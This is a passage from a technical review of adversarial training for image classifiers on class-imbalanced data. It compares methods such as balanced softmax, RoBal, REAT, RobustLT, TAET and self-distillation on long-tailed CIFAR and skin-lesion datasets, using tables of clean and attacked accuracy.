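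Weighting raised both overall accuracies in three of the four cases, but not in the last, where the five tail classes had 250 images between them. Each of those images had a weight of about 78, so together they carried 44% of the total weight.

Waiting until epoch 160 of 200 to apply the weights avoided the damage to clean accuracy, which reached 53.4% in the last case. On the exponential dataset with the same ratio, however, the delay left tail accuracy under PGD at 10.6%, compared with 26.5% for weights applied from the start.

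Adversarial training is not always sensitive to weights. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the same weights changed overall clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points and accuracy under PGD by at most 0.3 points on all four kinds of training set. This could fit the separation account if the networks separated the digits well, but the paper does not test whether they did.

Wang and colleagues tested whether better separation helps. Their method, SRAT, adds a loss term that draws the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. On the step-imbalanced dataset with an imbalance ratio of 100, adding this term to delayed class weights raised tail accuracy from 22.9% to 40.2% on clean images and from 3.4% to 11.7% under PGD. The gains were only 2 to 3 points when the term was added to the LDAM loss, which already gives rare classes wider margins. Larger tail weights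 continued to raise SRAT's clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly.

All these robustness figures come from PGD, so some could be falsely high, especially those for LDAM, which rescales the network's last layer. The clean accuracies do not have this problem.

### A comparison of methods under AutoAttack

In 2021, Wu and colleagues compared about fifteen corrections inside adversarial training. They used CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 50 and a WideResNet-34-10, which is much larger than a ResNet-18. The table shows the main types of correction.

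| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.33% | 28.15% | 34.18 |
| Class-balanced resampling | 58.62% | 24.25% | 34.37 |
| Reweighting | 64.33% | 29.01% | 35.32 |
| LDAM margin | 63.24% | 28.70% | 34.54 |
| Logit adjustment in training | 74.46% | 30.55% | 43.91 |
| Last layer retrained for one epoch, balanced sampling | 70.88% | 28.59% | 42.29 |
| Logit adjustment after training | 74.25% | 30.45% | 43.80 |

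Resampling was worse than no correction. It repeatedly shows the network the same few tail images, which probably leads to overfitting. Retraining only the last layer with the same sampling did not cause this harm and raised clean accuracy by 8.6 points.

The two forms of logit adjustment gave almost identical results. In the Gaussian model they lead to the same threshold under attack, and the prediction held for a large network on images. The uncorrected network had already learned the features needed to recognise many more tail images, and subtracting a constant from each score was enough to classify them correctly. This suggests that much of the tail's poor clean accuracy was a threshold problem.

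The low score for reweighting is weaker evidence against class weights than it seems, because that row used a class-balanced focal loss, according to the paper's supplement. This loss also reduces the weight of images that the network already classifies confidently. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues on the exponential dataset with a ratio of 100, the focal version had a clean accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 57.5% for class weights alone. The reweighting row therefore does not show whether plain class weights work better than logit adjustment under attack.

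With 10,000 test images, each AutoAttack figure has a standard error of about 0.45 points. The 2.4-point gain from logit adjustment is much larger than that, but the 0.9-point gain from reweighting could be due to chance. The standard error does not include variation between training runs.

### Boundary error

The last column of the table shows the boundary risk introduced earlier, which Wu and colleagues call boundary error. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy minus boundary error. Logit adjustment in training raised clean accuracy by 12.1 points, but boundary error grew by 9.7, so robust accuracy rose by only 2.4.

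One reason is that the newly correct images tend to lie close to the boundary. The uncorrected network misclassified them, and shifting the threshold moves the boundary only just past them, so an attacker can easily push them back across it.

The head classes also lose protection. In the worked example with two Gaussian classes, full weighting moved the threshold from 1.39 to the midpoint, 0. At 1.39, boundary error is 16.2% for the minority class and 2.1% for the majority class. At 0, it is 15.0% for both. The average of the two rises from 9.2% to 15.0%, and all of the increase comes from the majority class, which is now closer to the boundary.

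Networks show the same effect. Wu and colleagues found that head classes were more robust after adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT than on the full, balanced CIFAR-10, even though the balanced dataset is larger. The bias towards head classes protects them from attack, and any correction for imbalance removes part of that protection.

An increase in boundary error therefore doesn't necessarily make a classifier worse. In the Gaussian example, the midpoint has the larger boundary error but the lowest possible balanced robust error. A constant classifier has no boundary error, but only because it makes the same prediction for every input.

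Wu and colleagues treat a small boundary error, the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, as a goal, and favour a cosine classifier partly because its gap was among the smallest. Without any correction for imbalance, the gap was 29.36 points for the cosine classifier and 34.18 for the ordinary classifier. The cosine classifier's gap was smaller because its clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was also lower, by 0.9 points.

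They also trained on a balanced dataset with as many images in total as CIFAR-10-LT, to try to separate the effect of class priors from the effect of having less data. Accuracy was lower than on the full dataset in every class, but it did not decline steadily from head to tail as the long-tailed network's did. This rules out total size as the cause of the decline but does not show that the priors caused it, because the rarest class in CIFAR-10-LT also had far fewer images (100) than each class in the small balanced dataset (about 1,400).

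### RoBal

Wu and colleagues combined several of these ideas in RoBal. It scores class $c$ by $s\cos\theta_c$, where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the image's features and the class's weight vector, and $s$ is a constant. The training loss then adds a bias $b_c$ to every class, which gives the adjusted score $h_c=s\cos\theta_c+b_c$, and lowers the true class's cosine by a margin $m_y$:

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{c\ne y}e^{\,h_c-h_y+s\,m_y}\Big),$$

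$$b_c=\tau_b\ln n_c,\qquad m_c=\frac{\tau_m}{s}\ln\frac{n_c}{n_{\min}}+m_0 .$$

Adding the bias $b_c$ gives balanced softmax with an adjustable scale. Used alone, the bias lets a head-class image count as correct even when a tail class scores higher. The margin $m_c$, which is larger for head classes, partly offsets this effect.

With $s=10$, $\tau_b=1.5$, $\tau_m=0.3$, $m_0=0.1$ and 50 airplane images for every truck image in the training set, the two classes tie in the loss on a truck image when the cosine for "truck" is 0.69 higher than the cosine for "airplane". On an airplane image, they tie when the cosine for "airplane" is 0.37 lower than the cosine for "truck". Without the class-dependent part of the margin, it would be 0.49 lower.

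RoBal also includes the TRADES penalty and can shift the scores again after training. One of its two published settings reached 74.51% on clean images and 32.04% under AutoAttack, and the other reached 75.52% and 31.72%. Logit adjustment with an ordinary classifier reached 74.46% and 30.55%, so RoBal's other components together added at most 1.5 points of robust accuracy.

RoBal's experiments also show that it makes little difference whether the correction is applied during or after training. With a cosine classifier and a uniform margin, the network had a clean accuracy of 63.17% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 29.13%. Shifting the scores after training raised these to 75.51% and 31.24%. Making the correction in the loss instead gave 73.93% and 31.52%. With a stronger correction in the loss, a further shift after training brought no benefit, as expected if both have the same effect.

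### Balanced softmax alone

In 2024, Yue and colleagues added RoBal's components to adversarial training one at a time, using RoBal's training settings and a ResNet-18.

| Components | CIFAR-10-LT, clean | CIFAR-10-LT, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100-LT, clean | CIFAR-100-LT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 54.91% | 26.75% | 44.32% | 13.91% |
| + balanced softmax (AT-BSL) | 70.21% | 29.48% | 45.78% | 16.35% |
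| + cosine classifier | 71.99% | 28.43% | 41.83% | 13.14% |
| + TRADES penalty | 69.31% | 28.64% | 37.50% | 12.87% |
| + class-aware margin (full RoBal) | 70.34% | 29.54% | 45.93% | 16.42% |

Balanced softmax alone (AT-BSL) matched the full RoBal method on both datasets. On CIFAR-10-LT, it took 21 seconds per epoch, compared with 39 for RoBal, and used a little over half the memory. With a WideResNet-34-10, RoBal led under AutoAttack by 0.28 points on CIFAR-10-LT and 0.06 on CIFAR-100-LT. On a long-tailed version of Tiny ImageNet, RoBal scored 8.98%, below both AT-BSL (11.83%) and adversarial training with no correction (11.37%).

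On CIFAR-100-LT, the class-aware margin raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.6 points when added last. But it mostly offset harm from the cosine classifier and the TRADES penalty, which a developer can avoid by leaving those two out.

Yue and colleagues also searched for better RoBal settings, because unequal tuning might have favoured the simpler method, AT-BSL. RoBal's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT rose to 31.61%, compared with 31.78% for AT-BSL with its own tuned settings. They then varied the scale of the balanced softmax correction from 0 to 20. On CIFAR-10-LT, AutoAttack accuracy was highest at a scale of 1, the value that makes the loss consistent for balanced error without an attacker. The scale mattered less on CIFAR-100-LT.

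### Adjusting the attack as well as the loss

Adversarial training uses a loss twice, once to find the perturbation and once to update the network. A developer can put the correction in either place or in both. Wu and colleagues compared the options on CIFAR-10-LT:

| Where the correction goes | Logit adjustment, clean | Logit adjustment, AutoAttack | Reweighting, clean | Reweighting, AutoAttack |
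|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 62.29% | 26.78% | 62.29% | 26.78% |
| Attack only | 64.09% | 27.31% | 66.77% | 21.07% |
| Update only | 71.33% | 27.82% | 62.76% | 27.77% |
| Both | 73.00% | 28.28% | 62.78% | 27.94% |

Most of the benefit of logit adjustment came from using it in the update. Using it in the attack as well added 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.5 points under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack gain is small next to other sources of variation. For example, these runs used a batch size of 128 instead of 64, and this change lowered AutoAttack accuracy with logit adjustment in the update by 2.7 points.

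With two classes, adding log priors to the attack's loss should not change the attack. The loss then depends only on the gap between the two scores, and adding a constant to that gap does not change which perturbation makes it smallest. With more classes, the log priors affect which wrong class the attack targets, making head classes more likely targets because their scores receive the largest additions.

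A class weight in the attack should have no effect, however many classes there are, because it multiplies every entry of an image's gradient by the same positive number and PGD uses only the signs. Yet "reweighting" in the attack alone cut AutoAttack accuracy to 21.07%, probably again because of the focal loss, which changes more than the class weights.

RoBal leaves the attack's loss uncorrected, and Cho and colleagues use balanced softmax only when updating the network. Zhang and colleagues object that a network biased towards head classes generates biased perturbations, which then reinforce the bias. To address this, they change the perturbation budgets instead of the attack's loss.

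### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments confirm that balanced softmax helps. The table compares adversarial training with and without it on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50.

| Experiment | Clean, without | Clean, with | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | 62.33% | 74.46% | 28.15% | 30.55% |
| Yue and colleagues, 2024, RoBal's settings | 54.91% | 70.21% | 26.75% | 29.48% |
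| Yue and colleagues, 2024, own settings | 49.35% | 68.89% | 25.76% | 31.78% |
| Cho and colleagues, 2025 | 52.71% | 68.43% | 27.57% | 32.27% |

In every row, clean accuracy rises about three to six times as much as robust accuracy. Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10-LT in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*. Clean accuracy rose from 56.33% to 70.04%, and robust accuracy rose from 26.28% to 31.98%.

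Averaging over all classes can hide most of the gains on rare classes. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 10, Cho and colleagues found that balanced softmax raised overall clean accuracy by only 2.7 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.3 points. On the ten rarest classes, clean accuracy rose from 20.4% to 33.1% and accuracy under PGD rose from 7.7% to 12.4%.

The studies disagree about whether the rest of RoBal adds anything. Yue and colleagues found that it made almost no difference on the CIFAR datasets. Cho and colleagues found RoBal 3.4 points worse than AT-BSL under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-LT. On the same dataset, Zhao and colleagues found it 1.5 points better in robust accuracy overall and 4.0 points better on tail classes.

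If that last comparison used PGD, RoBal's cosine classifier may have inflated its robust accuracy. But RoBal also led by 2.4 points on clean images, which a weak attack can't explain. Zhao and colleagues may have tested a different version of RoBal, because they describe its biases as estimated from the network's errors during training, whereas the original method computes them from class counts. On Tiny ImageNet, balanced softmax alone did better in their experiments, both on clean images and overall under attack.

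Balanced softmax also loses part of its effect late in training. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, it raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on the rarest class from 12.7% to 63.2% at the best checkpoint, but only from 20.8% to 50.1% at the last. With a WideResNet-34-10, its advantage fell from 48 points to 22 between those checkpoints. Additive corrections fade in ordinary training as a network comes to fit its training data perfectly, and this looks like the same process, delayed by the attack. The advantage fell further in the larger network, which is consistent with that explanation because a larger network can fit perturbed images more closely.

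## Experiments: changing the attacks, the data or the teacher

Balanced softmax moves the boundaries between classes, but it does not add training images for rare classes. CIFAR-10-LT has only 100 truck images at an imbalance ratio of 50. In *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, Li, Xu and Zhang (2023) compared a ResNet-18 trained on this dataset with one trained on a balanced dataset of the same total size, about 1,400 images per class. The attack budget was 8/255.

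| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed data, no correction | 51.28% | 27.71% |
| Long-tailed data, balanced softmax | 66.99% | 31.15% |
| Long-tailed data, REAT | 67.33% | 32.08% |
| Balanced data, same total size | 72.98% | 37.75% |

Balanced softmax closes 72% of the gap in clean accuracy between the first and last rows, but only 34% of the gap under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack gap between balanced softmax and balanced data also grows with the imbalance, from 2.7 points at a ratio of 10 to 8.6 at a ratio of 100.

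Li and colleagues conclude that imbalance harms robustness more than a small dataset does. But the balanced dataset has far more truck images, as in the similar comparison by Wu and colleagues, so a shortage of tail data could explain the remaining gap. Several methods try to make better use of the few tail images by changing the attacks during training, varying the images, or adding a second network as a teacher.

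### Where the training attacks land

When Li and colleagues trained on balanced CIFAR-10, the network's predictions on attacked images were spread evenly over the ten classes. After training on CIFAR-10-LT, it assigned most attacked images to head classes, whatever their true label. This fits how PGD works, since it pushes an image mainly towards the wrong classes to which the network already gives a fairly high probability. Attacks on truck images therefore mostly test the boundary between trucks and head classes such as airplanes, and rarely the boundary with tail classes such as ships.

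Their method, REAT (re-balancing adversarial training), tries to spread the attacks out. It counts how many attacked images the network assigned to each class $c$ in the previous epoch. From this count, $m_c$, and the number of training images in the class, $n_c$, it computes an "effective number":

$$E_c=\frac{1-\beta_c^{\,m_c}}{1-\beta_c},\qquad \beta_c=\frac{n_c-1}{n_c}.$$

The weight of class $c$ in the attack's loss is proportional to $1/E_c$, so classes that the network predicted for few attacked images get more weight. REAT updates the network with balanced softmax, plus a term that draws the features of each tail class together and pushes them away from those of other classes.

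The published formula for the rebalanced attack multiplies each image's loss by the weight of its true class, which should have no effect on PGD because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. Li and colleagues report a fivefold rise in attacked images that the network assigns to tail classes, but they combined the weights with losses for long-tailed data, and those losses alone could produce such a rise.

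The accuracies also suggest that the attack weights have little effect. Balanced softmax alone scored 31.15% under AutoAttack, and adding REAT's attack weights raised this to 31.68%. Four other weighting schemes scored between 31.05% and 31.50%. The standard errors over three runs were 0.1 to 0.7 points, so these differences could all be due to chance. Adding the feature term raised the score to 32.08%, but even this total gain of 0.93 points over balanced softmax alone is less than twice its standard error.

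Other teams found smaller gains with the same architecture and imbalance ratio. REAT beat balanced softmax under AutoAttack by 0.4 points in the experiments of Yue and colleagues and by 0.2 points in those of Cho and colleagues. Cho and colleagues also measured PGD accuracy on the rarest class, which was 29.1% with REAT and 22.0% with balanced softmax. But Zhao and colleagues found REAT 0.8 points worse under PGD on the eight rarest classes. REAT increased the time per epoch from 46 to 54 seconds on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50, and from 53 to 75 seconds on CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 20.

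### Larger training budgets for rare classes

RobustLT, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, changes the strength of the attacks. Let $R_c$ be the size of the largest class divided by the size of class $c$, and $\pi_c$ the prior of class $c$. The training budget for that class is

$$\varepsilon_c=\varepsilon\left[(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln R_c}}{\sum_j \pi_j\sqrt{\ln R_j}}\right].$$

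The average budget over all training images remains $\varepsilon$, and $\alpha$ controls how much the budget varies between classes. With the published setting of $\alpha=0.3$ and an imbalance ratio of 50, the budget rises from 5.6/255 for the largest class to 12.9/255 for the smallest. The attacker's budget at test time is still 8/255 for every class.

RobustLT also increases all the budgets gradually from zero over the first 80% of training on CIFAR-10-LT. Zhang and colleagues justify this warm-up with an upper bound on the final robust error. The bound grows when the perturbed images change a lot from one update to the next, as they do early in training. Warm-ups on balanced data usually last at most 20% of training and have little effect.

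Unequal attack budgets can have a lasting effect even when the effect of class weights fades. In the earlier toy example, the common examples were at position 0 and the one rare example was at position 1. If the attacker can move common examples by 0.2 and the rare one by 0.6, training has to separate points at 0.2 and 0.4. After a perfect fit, the boundary settles midway between them at 0.3, closer to the common class. If both budgets were 0.2, it would settle at 0.5 whatever the class weights.

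When the classes overlap, there is a limit to what budgets can do. The paper does not give this limit, but a short calculation from its Gaussian model does. In the one-dimensional version described earlier, with means of $\pm\mu$ and a majority class $r$ times as common as the minority, $\mu$ minus the majority's budget must be at least $\sqrt{2\ln r}$. This is easiest to satisfy when the majority's budget is zero, so budgets can return the threshold to 0 only if

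$$\ln r\le\frac{\mu^2}{2}.$$

Changing the attack budgets alone can therefore offset a majority of at most 1.6:1 when $\mu=1$, 7.4:1 when $\mu=2$ and 90:1 when $\mu=3$. A 50:1 majority requires $\mu$ to be at least 2.8, which separates the classes so widely that a threshold at the midpoint would misclassify less than 0.3% of each without an attacker. Reaching any of these limits would also require training the majority class without attacks.

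Class weights have no such limit, so it may be better to combine budgets with a correction for the priors than to replace the correction with budgets. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50 support this. RobustLT without balanced softmax had a clean accuracy of 56.71%, compared with 70.04% for balanced softmax. Their accuracies under PGD were closer, at 30.88% and 31.98%.

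Zhang and colleagues added RobustLT to six existing methods, using a WideResNet-28-10 and the same dataset and ratio. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Existing method | Alone | With RobustLT |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 26.15% | 27.49% |
| AWP | 27.50% | 27.59% |
| REAT | 27.11% | 29.98% |
| TAET | 27.88% | 29.64% |
| RoBal | 28.92% | 31.03% |
| Balanced softmax with augmentation | 34.57% | 37.49% |

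RobustLT helped in every case, although the gain for AWP is negligible. The three largest gains came on top of methods that already correct for the class priors, as expected from the limit on budgets. RobustLT needs no extra attack steps, so it adds almost no training time.

RobustLT can lower clean accuracy. At an imbalance ratio of 100, adding it to balanced softmax with augmentation raised PGD accuracy from 34.94% to 39.25% but reduced clean accuracy from 75.08% to 73.54%.

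### Correcting particular confusions

A larger budget for trucks strengthens the attack on every truck image, but it does not tell the network which class it should keep trucks away from. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues proposed a method that uses the pattern of errors between classes. Every ten epochs, it attacks a subset of the training images and records the class in which each one lands. It then scores every pair of a true class $i$ and a wrong class $j$:

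$$G_{ij}=P_{ij}\,\sqrt{\frac{n_j}{n_{\max}}}\,\frac{1}{d_{ij}},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the share of attacked images of class $i$ that the network labels $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the average features of the two classes. A pair scores highly if the confusion is frequent, the wrong class is common and the two classes have similar features.

For each true class, the method keeps the three wrong classes with the highest scores. It penalises the network unless the true class outscores all three by a set margin. If the network usually misclassifies attacked trucks as cars and rarely as frogs, training concentrates on the boundary between trucks and cars. The method also gives classes with low robust accuracy a larger weight in the loss and a stronger penalty for predictions that change under attack.

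The method also includes RobustLT's budgets and balanced softmax, so its lead over RobustLT does not come only from using the confusions. The next table separates the effects of these parts for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50. The tail is the eight rarest classes.

| Method | Clean, all | PGD, all | PGD, tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustLT | 56.44% | 31.38% | 18.57% |
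| Balanced softmax without feedback or margins | 64.60% | 32.96% | 22.31% |
| Full method without margins | 67.92% | 35.41% | 24.61% |
| Full method | 68.29% | 34.92% | 27.06% |
| Full method without balanced softmax | 56.10% | 32.38% | 20.49% |

The full method beats RobustLT by 8.5 points in tail accuracy under PGD. Balanced softmax accounts for about 3.7 of those points, and anyone using RobustLT could add it directly. The other 4.8 come from the feedback and the margins. The margins raise tail accuracy by 2.5 points and lower average accuracy by 0.5.

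The attacked subset comes from the training data, which could limit the method on very rare classes. Once a network has memorised its 100 training images of trucks, its error rate on the trucks in that subset will understate its error rate on new ones.

With a WideResNet-28-10 and AWP, the method scored 37.37% overall and 30.55% on the tail under AutoAttack, compared with 35.01% and 24.70% for RobustLT. These results are somewhat uncertain because the paper's PGD and AutoAttack figures seem to come from different networks. A WideResNet with ordinary adversarial training scored 26.86% under PGD but 28.90% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack. The method probably adds little computation, since it analyses the errors only once every ten epochs.

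### Robust overfitting and augmentation

Robust overfitting occurs because a network can memorise its training images even when an attacker perturbs them again in every epoch. On long-tailed data, it can cancel the benefit of balanced softmax. Yue and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 with balanced softmax, and its AutoAttack accuracy was 32.80% at its best checkpoint but 26.45% at its last. The latter is below the 27.07% that adversarial training with no correction reached at its best checkpoint.

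Yue and colleagues tried to prevent memorisation with data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. RandAugment, for example, draws from 14 operations such as rotating an image, shearing it or changing its brightness. They expected augmentation to reduce overfitting, as it does on balanced data. It also raised the accuracy of the best checkpoint, an effect that earlier studies on balanced data had not found.

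The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50. The augmented ResNet-18 used RandAugment, and the augmented WideResNet used AutoAugment, which applies combinations of operations that an automated search selected.

| Method | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, last | WideResNet-34-10, best | WideResNet-34-10, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBal | 29.54% | 25.63% | 30.49% | 25.71% |
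| Balanced softmax | 31.78% | 26.97% | 32.80% | 26.45% |
| Balanced softmax with augmentation | 34.24% | 33.44% | 37.15% | 35.11% |

The paper's headline gain over RoBal is 6.66 points, from 30.49% to 37.15%. Balanced softmax without augmentation accounts for 2.31 points, and augmentation adds 4.35. With the ResNet-18, augmentation also helped at every imbalance ratio tested, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. Augmentation needs the least computation of these remedies because it uses neither extra attack steps nor a second network.

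Yue and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied training images. Of the 14 operations in RandAugment, only contrast adjustment improved robustness when used alone, but robustness rose as they allowed more types. Three operations that alter brightness and colour were harmful on their own, yet adding them to the other 11 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 32.12% to 34.24%.

The same experiment also counts against a simple version of this explanation. The 11 operations include rotations, shifts and colour changes, but using them all together gave a gain of only 0.34 points over no augmentation, so the choice of operations may matter as much as their number.

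Robust overfitting may also explain why RobustLT helped one network much more than three others. Adding RobustLT to balanced softmax with augmentation raised PGD accuracy by 4.1 points on a WideResNet-28-10, but by only 0.5 on a ResNet-18, 0.6 on a ResNet-50 and 0.8 on a small vision transformer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method suits large networks.

Another possibility is that a long warm-up mainly reduces overfitting, and that augmentation had already left the ResNet-18 with little overfitting. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, an augmented ResNet-18 lost only 0.8 points of PGD accuracy between its best and last checkpoints, while the WideResNet-34-10 lost 2.8. When Zhao and colleagues added RobustLT to ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18, PGD accuracy rose by 4.6 points. Training with the warm-up alone, with and without augmentation, would help settle the question.

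### A teacher trained on balanced data

Cho and colleagues instead train two copies of the same architecture, one after the other. The first, the teacher, learns by ordinary adversarial training from a balanced sample of the data. The second, the student, learns from the full long-tailed dataset and from the teacher. This is called self-distillation because the two networks have the same design. With $x'$ for the perturbed version of an image $x$, $f$ for the student and $f_B$ for the teacher, the student's loss is

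$$L_{\text{balanced softmax}}\big(f(x'),y\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{distil}}\big(f(x'),f_B(x)\big).$$

The second term pulls the student's output on the perturbed image towards the teacher's output on the original. On CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50, the balanced sample has 2,500 images of each class. The dataset has only 100 truck images, so each appears 25 times on average. Eight of the ten classes need repeated images, so most of the balancing is oversampling. Wu and colleagues had found that class-balanced resampling made adversarial training worse, but here only the teacher trains on the resampled data, and for just 30 epochs.

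At the best checkpoints compared earlier, self-distillation raised a ResNet-18's PGD accuracy on the rarest class from 22.0% with balanced softmax to 36.9%, and its clean accuracy on that class by 10.6 points. AutoAttack accuracy over all classes rose by only 2 points. The rarest class has 1,000 test images, so both gains on the rarest class are unlikely to be due to chance.

The teacher's accuracy does not fully explain these gains. The next table shows results on CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 10, where the tail is the ten rarest classes.

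| Network | Clean, all | PGD, all | Clean, tail | PGD, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced softmax | 45.38% | 18.04% | 33.1% | 12.4% |
| Teacher | 35.71% | 14.94% | 34.6% | 14.1% |
| Student | 46.13% | 22.42% | 38.9% | 17.9% |

The teacher is worse than balanced softmax overall and only slightly better on the tail, yet the student beats both on every measure. Under PGD, the student beats balanced softmax by 4.4 points across all classes and 5.5 on the tail, so most of the benefit is not specific to rare classes. Part of the benefit may come from having any teacher, because a teacher's output gives a probability for every class, which is harder to memorise than a single correct label. Consistent with this, the student loses little accuracy between its best and last checkpoints.

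The choice of teacher still matters. Cho and colleagues also tried three teachers trained on the long-tailed data, one each with balanced softmax, REAT and RoBal. All three had better overall accuracy than the balanced teacher, which still produced the best student.

If self-distillation works partly by reducing overfitting, augmentation should achieve some of the same gain. Cho and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-100-LT with the same network, ratio and attacks:

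| Method | AutoAttack, all | PGD, tail |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced softmax | 15.73% | 12.4% |
| Balanced softmax with AutoAugment | 18.66% | 16.4% |
| Self-distillation | 18.73% | 17.9% |
| Self-distillation with AutoAugment | 20.08% | 18.0% |

Augmentation alone nearly matches self-distillation across all classes and gives about three quarters of its gain on tail classes. Using both adds another 1.35 points under AutoAttack but almost nothing on tail classes.

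Using a teacher considerably increases the computation needed for training. On CIFAR-10-LT, the teacher's 30 epochs on 25,000 images require 750,000 attacked images, compared with 1.4 million for the student's 100 epochs. This adds about half again to the computation for generating attacks, and the student also needs the teacher's output for every image.

Neither the teacher nor balanced softmax gives high accuracy under attack on classes with very few examples. On CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 50, the smallest class has ten images. PGD accuracy on the ten rarest classes was 5.2% with self-distillation and 4.2% with balanced softmax.

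### Starting from clean images

TAET, the 2025 method of Wang, Guo and colleagues, changes the training schedule. The network first trains on clean images with ordinary cross-entropy, to learn stable features. It then trains on attacked images with a loss that penalises differences in loss between classes. Clean epochs take less computation, because an epoch with ten steps of PGD needs roughly ten extra forward and backward passes through the network for every batch.

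RobustLT's warm-up follows a similar idea, since its first perturbations are close to zero. But TAET switches abruptly from clean to attacked images, and it responds to class losses instead of class sizes.

Zhao and colleagues compared TAET with other methods using a ResNet-18, balanced test sets and 20-step PGD attacks. The imbalance ratio was 50 for CIFAR-10-LT and 10 for CIFAR-100-LT, and the tail is the rarest 80% of classes. Their own method is added here to ordinary adversarial training.

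| Method | CIFAR-10-LT, clean | CIFAR-10-LT, PGD | CIFAR-10-LT, PGD tail | CIFAR-100-LT, clean | CIFAR-100-LT, PGD tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced softmax | 70.04% | 31.98% | 22.75% | 45.90% | 17.10% |
| REAT | 69.59% | 31.41% | 21.91% | 45.49% | 16.59% |
| TAET | 65.45% | 33.32% | 26.12% | 43.65% | 15.94% |
| Confusion-geometry method | 71.80% | 35.31% | 27.93% | 48.25% | 18.19% |

On CIFAR-10-LT, TAET has 4.6 points lower clean accuracy than balanced softmax but 3.4 points higher tail accuracy under PGD. That could be a reasonable tradeoff where attacks on rare classes are the main concern. On CIFAR-100-LT, TAET is worse on both measures.

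The loss of clean accuracy is larger under severe imbalance. Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100. TAET's clean accuracy was 57.89%, compared with 51.01% for adversarial training with no correction. REAT reached 64.88%, RoBal 69.42%, and balanced softmax with augmentation 75.08%. TAET's results had a standard deviation of 3.2 points over three random long-tailed training sets, compared with less than 0.7 for each of the other methods.

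## Evidence from applications with real imbalance or real attackers

Researchers made trucks rare in CIFAR-10-LT by removing 4,900 of the 5,000 truck images, and the 100 that remain look much like the ones removed. In data from a hospital or a bank, a rare class may also be more varied than the others, and people may deliberately disguise its members. Few studies use such data, and hardly any of them compare a balanced loss with an ordinary one under attack.

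### Skin lesions and other medical images

The closest comparison is Wang and colleagues' test of TAET on DermaMNIST, a seven-class set of skin-lesion images. Its imbalance ratio of 58.66 comes from the source collection; no images were removed to create it. The table gives balanced accuracy at an attack budget of 8/255. A classifier that always predicts the same class would score 14.3% in every column.

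| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 18.89% | 12.48% | 10.50% |
| ADT | 26.23% | 19.04% | 17.81% |
| Balanced softmax (AT-BSL) | 48.55% | 27.85% | 21.04% |
| TAET | 48.42% | 29.26% | 21.74% |

Balanced softmax beats ADT by 22 points on clean images but by only 3 points under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy also improved far more than robust accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT, so the pattern seems to carry over to natural imbalance. The comparison is rough because ADT also generates its attacks differently and the table has no row for standard adversarial training.

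TAET led balanced softmax by 5.5 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, but by only 0.7 points here, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues report that every method's results varied a lot on the very rare classes.

Adversarial training can work much better on medical images than these figures suggest. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, 2026) used TRADES to train networks on five other MedMNIST datasets. Balanced accuracy under AutoAttack was between 57% and 74%, compared with roughly zero after ordinary training. But their attack budget was half as large, at 4/255, and they tuned each model extensively. They did not test a correction for imbalance or report errors by class, so their results do not show whether the networks still classified rare diagnoses correctly under attack.

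Few people have a reason to attack a skin photograph, so robustness in medicine may matter more as protection against blur, noise and poor contrast. In Mouton and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised balanced accuracy on corrupted retinal scans from 27.72% to 60.90% but lowered accuracy on clean scans from 82.90% to 72.60%.

### When the attacker disguises only one class

Fraudsters disguise fraudulent payments, but nobody has much reason to make a legitimate payment look fraudulent. Malware and network intrusions are similar. Balanced robust error assumes attacks on both classes, so it overstates the false alarms in these applications. A better measure combines the false-alarm rate on unaltered negatives, $e_-$, with the miss rate on attacked positives, $r_+$:

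$$\text{one-sided error}=\tfrac12\,e_-+\tfrac12\,r_+ .$$

In the earlier Gaussian model, a one-sided attack moves the positives' effective mean to $\mu-\varepsilon$ and leaves the negatives' mean at $-\mu$. The best threshold is the midpoint, $-\varepsilon/2$, which is the −0.25 given earlier for $\mu=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. Each effective mean is then 0.75 standard deviations from the threshold, so both error rates are 22.7%.

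| Threshold | False alarms | Misses, clean | Misses, attacked | Clean balanced error | One-sided error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| −0.25 | 22.7% | 10.6% | 22.7% | 16.6% | 22.7% |

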